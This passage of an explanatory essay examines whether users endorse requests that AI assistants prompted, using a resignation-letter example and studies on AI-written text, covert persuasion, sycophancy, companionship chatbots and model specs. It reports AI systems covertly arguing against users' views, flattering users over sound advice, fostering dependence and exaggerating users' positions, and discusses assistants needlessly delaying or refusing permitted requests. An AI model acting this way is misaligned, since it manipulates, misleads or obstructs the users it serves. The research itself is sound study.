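Now suppose the assistant offers the letter to all 100. An offer makes both groups more likely to ask for one, but it has a greater effect on people who would not have thought of it. Say that 80% of the 60 accept and 60% of the 40 accept, giving

48 / (48 + 24) = 67%.

Even when users type the same words, how strongly a request indicates what they would endorse depends on who raised the idea. An unprompted request is five times as likely from someone who would endorse resigning as from someone who would not, so it greatly raises the probability that the user would endorse it. Accepting the assistant's suggestion is only a third more likely from someone who would endorse resigning, so it barely moves the probability from the original 60%.

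| What the user does | Probability if they would endorse resigning | Probability if they would not | Updated chance that they would endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a letter unprompted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Accepts the assistant's offer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Accepts an offer designed to get a yes | 0.95 | 0.9 | 61% |
| Declines the ordinary offer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43% |

If developers improve an offer until nearly everyone accepts it, an acceptance reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. Training a system on acceptances can therefore make them useless as evidence. Refusals are more informative here because they are rare.

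Nobody has measured these probabilities for resignation letters, and they would vary between users. Who raised the idea also matters less when the assistant is already confident that the user would endorse it. If the probability starts at 95%, as it might for a spreadsheet formula, an unprompted request raises it to 99% and an acceptance raises it to 96%. An unprompted request can also originate with a friend, an advertisement or another assistant. If the user said in March that they were thinking of leaving, an offer in June to draft the letter takes up the user's own idea, so a yes deserves more weight than the table shows.

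An assistant's notes can omit who first suggested an idea. Suppose the assistant saves a note that the user wants to resign but leaves out that this was a reply to its own offer. In a later conversation, it might treat the note as a separate, unprompted statement and raise its estimate from 67% to 91%, although it has learned nothing new. Users can also carry such notes from one company's assistant to another's. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked people joining a new chatbot to bring a document of their preferences and instructions, written by the assistant they already used. This spares the user from starting again, but the new assistant has no way to check which preferences began as suggestions from the old one.

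### Approving words one would not have chosen

The user who accepts the offer of a letter must also approve the letter. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written text that people approve. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each considered three of 100 political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph.

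The researchers told participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited it in only 23% of cases, and most changes were small. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so using the AI's version saved them no work. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

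More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They found the AI versions clearer (by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more informative (by 23.4 points). They also thought the writers were more confident (by 7.8 points), more extreme in their politics (by 4.5 points), less angry, better educated and richer. All three models had similar effects. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from a complete paragraph.

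On average, participants rated the idea of seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 for acceptability, and seeming more extreme at 35. Yet they had approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

The writers might not have known about the problem. Röttger and colleagues ran another experiment, with 669 writers, in which some had to acknowledge a warning before editing the paragraph and again before choosing. One version of the warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which leaves the possibility that people accept the distortion in exchange for better writing. But a general warning doesn't point out which sentence goes too far, so someone can believe that AI exaggerates and still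 miss the exaggeration in a well-written paragraph about their own views.

The researchers also tried to remove the distortion from the model's output. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. They then used *reranking*, which chooses the best of several drafts. One reward model predicted what position readers would think the writer held after reading each AI draft. Another used the writer's listed reasons to predict what position readers would think the writer held after reading the writer's own paragraph. The system showed the writer the AI draft whose predicted position was closest to the one predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

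Reranking cut the exaggeration of people's positions by about 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people also preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. The reranked drafts made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI drafts did, and readers tend to associate these qualities with extremity. A company that chose between the two versions by how often users accepted the AI's paragraph would therefore keep the one that exaggerates their positions more.

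The experiment cannot rule out that people knowingly gave up some accuracy to be more impressive, which would be a legitimate choice. But nobody in it had much to lose, and the writers approved their paragraphs before anyone had responded to them, when they did not yet have a reason for regret. Röttger and colleagues accept that people may read more carefully when their jobs or reputations depend on the result.

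Similarly, a user who is nearly sure about leaving a job may approve a polished resignation letter that sounds completely sure, and a manager who might have offered a transfer may see no point in trying. The user's approval is good evidence that they like how the letter reads, but weaker evidence that they would endorse how final it sounds.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested whether an assistant that made such suggestions for months would change its users' opinions, and found very little change. They built a chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally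 into a conversation. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated that, in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of voters, too few to distinguish from none, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

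Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert version's conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. Rarity only partly explains the covert version's weak effect. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded than the rest. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

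Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried the same thing with stronger arguments might be caught.

This is good evidence against the fear that an assistant's passing remarks will gradually give people new convictions. In the writing experiments, by contrast, everyone spent several minutes composing an argument on the assistant's chosen subject. Velez and colleagues ran a similar test on their own platform. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Suggestions seem to have more influence when people are already attending to the subject.

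That condition usually holds when an assistant has shaped the request. The user who complains about work has raised the subject, and the assistant openly offers a letter in response. Participants in the open conversation about basic income recognised it as persuasion, and it still had a large effect. But the researchers measured that effect immediately afterwards, and some of it may have faded by the following week.

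Getting someone to accept an offer is also easier than changing their mind. The covert chatbot had to move people away from a position they had already stated, while the assistant only needs a yes from someone who may have no position. If the user agrees once, the resignation letter can go out even though their opinion of the job hasn't changed. A small effect on political opinions is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept an action that an assistant proposes, though this doesn't show that assistants' offers cause people to resign.

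### When a suggestion helps people discover what they want

A user can still be glad to have an idea that came from an assistant. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, and another agreed with points that had not been on their mind. People can also recognise a good statement of their view without being able to write it. Some of the participants who said an AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they wrote were probably right. When Ellis and Huang had people describe how they chose between lotteries, Claude's descriptions predicted their later choices better than their own descriptions did.

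Suggestions are especially useful to people who don't know what they could ask for. Sun and colleagues note that shoppers often arrive with vague or changing intentions, and Eltigani and colleagues cite evidence that people without expertise struggle to ask a chatbot useful questions. The user with the bad job may not know that their employer grants unpaid leave. If the assistant mentions it and the user takes a month off, the assistant will have shaped the request, but the user might well endorse it for years.

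It is hard to tell from a single yes whether the user has recognised something they wanted or just gone along with the offer. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing writers several alternatives, and keeping suggestions that could change the direction of a text away from the cursor, so that writers can consider them when they choose. Several alternatives would also make the user's answer more informative. Suppose the assistant mentions a transfer, a complaint, a week's leave and a resignation letter. Continuing the illustrative calculation, suppose also that 70% of users who would endorse resigning pick the letter, and 20% of the others do. Choosing the letter then raises the probability that the user would endorse resigning from 60% to 84%, almost as much as an unprompted request would.

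The assistant still decides what goes on a list, and WaLLM's users mostly picked whatever the chatbot displayed first. Someone who is tired may not want to read four options. Users can also write down their own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Mor Naaman, who worked on several of the experiments with biased assistants, told Science News that he does this so that he knows the original idea is his.

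## Whether people later stand by what they asked for and liked

A month after resigning, the user with the bad job may be relieved or may regret sending the letter. Asking them is the obvious way to find out, but later approval is an imperfect test because the assistant may have influenced it too. Few researchers have asked users this. Most have instead searched conversations for signs of regret, followed people's ratings over several weeks, or judged for themselves whether an assistant's advice did harm.

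### Regret over messages an assistant wrote

Some of the few direct observations of regret come from the 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. They distinguish three kinds of distortion. In *reality distortion*, a person comes to believe something false, such as that a forest is degraded scrubland. In *value judgment distortion*, the person knows about the forest and its wildlife but gives in to pressure from the assistant to put economic needs first, against their own values. In *action distortion*, the person's beliefs and values are intact, but they let the assistant write their public comment on a plan for the forest, and the comment misstates their position.

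The classifiers mostly looked for the potential for distortion. For value judgments, a user who regularly asks the assistant whether they are a good person counts as a moderate case, and one who trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance counts as a severe case. Severe cases were rare. The most frequent kind, potential reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. In these cases, the assistant had usually agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely made things up.

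Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), and they found signs of action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In these action distortion cases, the user had typically sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that the assistant drafted, and then came back upset. Many said that the message didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. These users are the closest real equivalent to someone who regrets an AI-written resignation letter, because they soon disowned words they had asked for and approved.

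Even this regret is hard to interpret. Many of the messages had led to a quarrel, a rejection or a blocked number. A person who has just been blocked may regret a message that they would defend a week later, or may regret the other person's reaction more than the message itself. The 0.018% is also a share of all conversations, most of which involve no personal message. Nobody knows how many AI-written messages people sent and were happy with, so the figure doesn't show how often people regret sending one.

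Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them kept believing. These users would pass a test of whether people stand by what they did, because they still lack the information that might change their minds.

Sharma and colleagues detected no value judgment distortion that had taken effect in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn against taking this as good news, because the classifier could find such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted an assistant's view of their partner sees no problem to report, and someone who sees the mistake two years later has little reason to return and tell the assistant. A single transcript also leaves out what the user did next, what they said in other conversations and what their friends thought.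 For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for distortion that took effect are probably too low.

### Thumbs up for the same kinds of conversation

Claude.ai users can rate conversations thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern was similar across topics.

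Where a distortion had taken effect, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if there were signs of action or value judgment distortion. (This sample did include cases of value judgment distortion that had taken effect.) The classifiers used expressions of regret as a sign that action and value judgment distortions had taken effect, so they were bound to pick out many unhappy users. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that users enjoy handing over a decision until they see the result, and no one tracked whether individual users changed their minds after giving a thumbs up.

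The ratings also call for caution because people who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so a thumbs up could be for one well-written sentence. No one knows how the same user would have rated a reply that asked for the user's own view. Still, if people had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, they would probably have given these conversations worse ratings than usual.

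Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favours replies that take over a user's judgment. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to tempt an assistant into giving such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose the best from larger and larger selections of them. The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment stayed about the same as the selections grew, so the reward model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor disfavoured them. However, the AI grader that sorted the replies was unreliable. It sometimes put two replies with identical advice in different categories because one of them added a remark such as "but you know best".

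### Showing people their own requests

In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a group led by Myra Cheng at Stanford and Lujain Ibrahim at Oxford came closer to asking people what they endorse. They separated requests for a verdict on a personal matter, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking for some ways to choose fitness goals. They recruited 52 Americans who regularly discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or Claude, and asked them how they thought they used the assistant. Participants then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, to a tool that sorted the requests and showed them charts with examples from their own messages.

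People had underestimated how often they asked for verdicts. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they meant to do it less. Unlike a thumbs up, people made this judgment away from the moment of asking and with relevant information in front of them, so it comes fairly close to reflective endorsement. However, the judgment is about a habit, and someone may wish they asked for verdicts less often without regretting any particular request.

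To avoid steering participants, the researchers asked only about the benefits of using AI and never suggested harms. But the charts labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see most of their messages under the first label. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study, and they may have been unusually curious about their own habits. Intentions are also weak evidence of what people will do, as with the employees who planned to save more for retirement and almost never did. In the years before the study, the odds that a participant's personal question asked for a verdict had been rising by about 40% a year.

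### Liking less and wanting more

A high rating on the first day may not last. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether friendly chatbots have a mild version of this effect.

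The researchers made five versions of a language model, Llama 3.1, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They did this by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that changes the model's internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, professed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to one version each and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

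In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A developer who relied on the first day's ratings would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' later advantage in engagement nearly threefold.

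Attachment grew in the meantime. Each week, participants said how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It increased over the month with every version, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones, and much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Afterwards, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Because the researchers had assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the relationship-seeking versions changed people's preferences.

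Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |

They regard liking that falls while wanting rises as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. If those people also talk about emotional matters instead of politics, the estimate is one more for every 11.

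Despite this attachment, people with relationship-seeking versions were no better off after a month than the others on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. Conversations about emotional topics left people in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than conversations about politics did. The friendlier versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect also faded over the month.

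These trials measured habituation and attachment, not regret. People can get used to their friends, or feel sad when a holiday ends, without regretting the friendship or the trip. A loneliness questionnaire also can't show whether a conversation was worth having, since someone may value an amusing chatbot as they would a television series, without any benefit to their health. In Frankfurt's terms, we would need to know whether the 23% wished they wanted the chatbot less. Some probably did, as smokers often do with cigarettes. Participants also hadn't asked for a companion, so the trials are better evidence of whether first impressions last than of whether people stand by their requests.

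### Advice that takes the user's side

A month of ratings at least comes from the users themselves, whereas in research on sycophancy, in which an assistant flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of good advice, other people have often decided what counts as harm. The best-known example, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

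Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such support. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum where readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side became about one point more convinced that they had been right than those whose chatbot criticised them. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones.

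Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its influence on them.

Whether listening to the advice harmed people depends on who judges. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had already judged who was in the wrong. In the real ones, Cheng and colleagues treated less willingness to apologise as a bad outcome, but they had no independent account of what had happened, and some of the 800 participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. The experiments show that people can give high ratings to advice that outsiders would call bad. Because participants answered the questions straight after the conversation,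 the experiments don't show whether they would later come to agree with the outsiders.

The comparison may also overstate the supportive chatbot's effect. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who have just heard a stern moral judgment may apologise more and rate the chatbot lower, whether or not the judgment is fair. With only these two groups, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

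### Follow-up experiments with neutral chatbots and none

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, after removing validating language from its replies. Two of them had also worked on the original experiments. In a test with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or see the other side less well, than discussing it with the neutral one. The original experiments measured willingness to make amends, so this is not an exact repeat, but it suggests that the critical chatbot produced a good part of the original difference.

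The preference for sycophancy held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day and picks the most sympathetic listener has made no mistake, and might well endorse the choice. It becomes a problem if they later rely on that listener to decide whether to resign.

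In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot had come close to making them feel as well understood as their friends and family did, which partly explained their lower satisfaction. Users are unlikely to trace such a small change back to a chatbot, so asking whether they regret using it could miss this kind of effect.

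*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who had none, which is the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to consult an assistant. Its 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how to forecast share prices or how much money to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

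Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions. Where a question had a correct answer, people who used the chatbot came somewhat closer to it. They also felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. An even more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people's views together, but did not push them further apart. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

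That last result need not contradict the finding that people prefer flattery, because the experiments offered different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with heavier flattery. People can prefer approval to condemnation and still find heavy flattery tiresome, as many ChatGPT users did when a 2025 update made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. The decisions also differed. Someone choosing investments has no quarrel to justify, and probably finds it easier to take in a counterargument than someone who has just fallen out with their sister.

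### Users who want to defer

Favourable ratings for handing over a decision may accurately reflect what users would endorse on reflection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and say that deference is not harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and some adults willingly give others authority over parts of their lives. Almost all the users who handed over moral judgments had asked outright for a verdict. Someone in the middle of a divorce might give a thumbs up to an assistant that writes every message to their former spouse, and still be grateful a year later to have been spared the work.

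Asking for a verdict can also help people find out what they think. *LLMs as Oracles* cites research on coin tosses in which people's reactions to the result reflected what they already wanted. A user who is disappointed to read "you should resign" has learned something about what they want. Cheng and colleagues doubt that assistants often help in this way, because a detailed and confident answer leaves less for the user to interpret than a coin does. The Claude.ai conversations partly support that doubt, since users seldom pushed back against the moral verdicts they received.

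A person who knowingly chooses to defer has a view about how they want to reach decisions, which Franklin and colleagues would call a preference-change preference. They should still hold that view after learning how often they defer and what came of it. The 52 people who looked through their chat histories had underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, so at least some of their deference wasn't deliberate. But anyone who saw the charts and was content to carry on has a strong claim to endorse the habit. A researcher who still counted it as harm would need a better reason than a preference for making up one's own mind.

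People may also want to defer on one part of a decision but not another. The users who regretted their messages had often been glad of help with the wording. A user who doesn't want to spend an evening writing a resignation letter can leave the wording to the assistant and still want to choose when to send it.

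## How an assistant can respond to a request it has reason to doubt

When a user types "Yes, write it and send it tonight", the assistant can do more than obey or refuse. It can treat the writing and the sending differently, and it can raise a concern or ask a question before it acts. Its main options, from least to most interfering, are to comply, comply but voice a concern, offer a version the user can undo, ask a question, suggest a delay, or decline.

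### Six replies to the same message

An assistant can simply comply by writing the letter and emailing it to the manager that night. If the user signed a contract with a new employer last week, this is the right response, and any other would get in the user's way.

An assistant can also do the work and add something the user may not know, for example that the contract requires a month's notice. This works for a draft, which the user can change after reading the comment, but not for sending an email, because the user would see the warning only after the email had been sent. If the assistant gives the warning first and waits for a reply, it is in effect asking a question.

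To keep the decision reversible, the assistant could save the letter as a draft, or schedule it for eight the next morning with a button to cancel. Either way the user can think again overnight, but if they do nothing, only the scheduled letter goes out. Defaults strongly affected enrolment in retirement plans, so the choice between these options could decide whether some users resign. Scheduling is closer to what the user asked for. The assistant must also make clear that it hasn't sent the letter yet, or the user will think they have already resigned.

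Asking a question interferes more, because the assistant waits for the user's answer before sending the message. The question can be about a fact ("Do you have another job lined up?") or about the action ("Shall I send this to your manager now, or leave it for you to read in the morning?").

Suggesting a delay goes further because the assistant takes a side. The user can easily decline, but an assistant that repeats the suggestion after they decline is obstructing them. Waiting can also leave the user worse off. For example, if a user wants to resign on the last day of the month and their notice period runs in whole calendar months, waiting until morning could keep them in the job for another month.

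Declining to send a user's resignation letter protects them very little, since they can email it themselves. They may also not consult the assistant about their next big decision, when it might have known something useful. An ordinary resignation gives no grounds for refusing, but the assistant would have grounds if someone else seemed to be typing from the user's account, or if the user wanted to attach the firm's confidential client list.

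### When a question is worth asking

Some simple arithmetic helps in choosing between acting and asking. Let p be the chance that the user would not endorse the action on reflection, and L what they lose if the assistant goes ahead anyway. A question prevents that loss with probability d. It can also put off someone who would have endorsed acting, with probability f, and that person loses G. Answering costs everyone a little effort, c. The value of asking is then

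p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G − c.

Suppose a question stops half the mistakes (d = ½) and wrongly deters a tenth of the people who were right (f = 1/10), and that answering it causes one unit of trouble. These figures and the others below are illustrative, except for the first two chances, which roughly match the earlier estimates for an accepted offer and an unprompted request.

| Request | p | L | G | Value of asking |
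|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letter, after accepting the assistant's offer | 1 in 3 | 600 | 300 | +79 |
| Send the letter, which was the user's own idea | 1 in 8 | 600 | 300 | +10 |
| Send the letter, with a new job already signed | 1 in 50 | 600 | 300 | −24 |
| Write a draft, after accepting the assistant's offer | 1 in 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The assistant has the same doubts in the first and last rows, but a draft is so easy to delete that asking about it wastes the user's time. The third row shows that a question can do harm even when the stakes are high. Almost everyone in that position has good reason to resign, so asking mainly makes a few of them hesitate.

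Frequent questions also lose their value. In the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI warned that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. At that point d and f both fall to nearly zero, and only the nuisance is left. One solution is to ask only when the action matters. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, lets an assistant shop on a user's behalf. Before each payment, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes.

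Another solution is to agree on limits beforehand. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant replies with one message that lists its assumptions, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before it starts. A user could similarly agree that the assistant may draft any email but must show them the final text before sending one to their employer. The question about the resignation letter then wouldn't surprise the user or make them wonder whether the assistant thought they were being rash.

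### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal request but to be careful about acting on what they infer. Claude's constitution (Askell et al., January 2026) lists five things for Claude to consider. The first is the user's *immediate desires*, the specific outcome they want from this exchange, which here is a letter sent tonight. *Final goals* are the reasons the user wants that outcome, such as no longer dreading Mondays. *Background desiderata* are standards the user wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping the letter polite because they may need a reference.

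The other two are the user's *autonomy* and *wellbeing*, and they can conflict. Askell and colleagues mostly illustrate the list with programming. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, without necessarily fixing them. If it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. If the user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. In the resignation case, this guidance favours mentioning the notice period and then respecting the user's answer.

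Askell and colleagues give no formula for weighing the five, because they generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. One reason is that a model trained on a narrow rule can learn something broader than its developers intended. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. A rule to always advise people to wait a night before resigning could have the same effect.

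In a passage on dependence, Askell and colleagues make reflective endorsement the test of whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable. A user who needs a piece of code may have no wish to learn programming, so relying on Claude for it is fine unless they have said they want to improve. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. A friend like that might listen to a complaint about work without offering to do anything about it.

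In the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back against a request that seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. OpenAI made its position more explicit in the edition it published on 29 October 2026. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", and so fails people in situations they did not foresee. It also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces their judgment with its own.

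OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or time to think, such as when they might regret an angry email on reflection. The model can raise such considerations, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If a user asks an assistant to send a resignation letter and the assistant expects them to change their mind, it may therefore say so, but it may not leave the letter unsent without telling them.

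Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email may be one of these, since most people can imagine regretting one. A resignation after a bad day in a bad year is harder, because both the anger and the decision may be justified. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI lowered the authority of its rule on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. This respects users who are tired of confirmations, but an instruction such as "stop asking, just send things", written while clearing routine emails, could still apply months later on the evening the user resigns.

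Neither document records what models actually do. Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new edition of the *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the *Model Spec* 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those tests cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so the averages don't show how often a model checks before sending something the user can't take back.

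### When the idea came from the assistant

An assistant that introduced the idea of resigning has duties that it wouldn't have if the user had arrived with the plan. The first is to remember that it introduced the idea, which can be difficult in a long conversation. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The model could then see the user's "yes" but not the offer the user was accepting.

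The assistant should also raise the options that were left out, such as a transfer, a formal complaint, some time off or doing nothing for now, ideally before the user sees a finished letter. Drafts are usually harmless, but people tend to accept AI-written text with few changes, as Röttger and colleagues found, so a polished letter gives resigning an advantage over options that are only a few words in a list. If the user has planned to leave for months, the assistant can just write the letter.

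When the assistant stores a note about the request afterwards, it could record what happened rather than a standing preference. Instead of "The user wants to resign", it could write "On 4 June, after a bad day, the user accepted the assistant's offer of a resignation letter, which has not been sent." That note remains true whatever the user decides later, and a future assistant can see that it is weak evidence of what the user wants.

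According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. It is fine for an assistant to apply a preference for metric units silently. But if it has noted that the user wants to resign and therefore stops mentioning training courses at their company, the user can't correct the note because they don't know it is influencing the advice.

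Finally, the assistant should ask in a way that doesn't favour its own proposal. "Ready for me to send it?" makes sending sound like the obvious next step, and "Are you sure you want to give up a steady income?" discourages it. A fairer version would be "Resigning was my suggestion, and I didn't mention a transfer, a complaint or some time off. Would you like to look at any of those, go ahead with the letter, or leave it for tonight?" People often pick the first option they see, so it makes sense to list the assistant's original proposal later.

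The tone of an offer is easier to fix than its content. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". Users may find the new wording less pushy, but an offer to write a resignation letter still presents only one option, however plainly the assistant words it.

These duties should depend on the stakes. An assistant that suggested sorting a spreadsheet by date doesn't need to remind the user that the idea was its own.

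### Evidence on asking first

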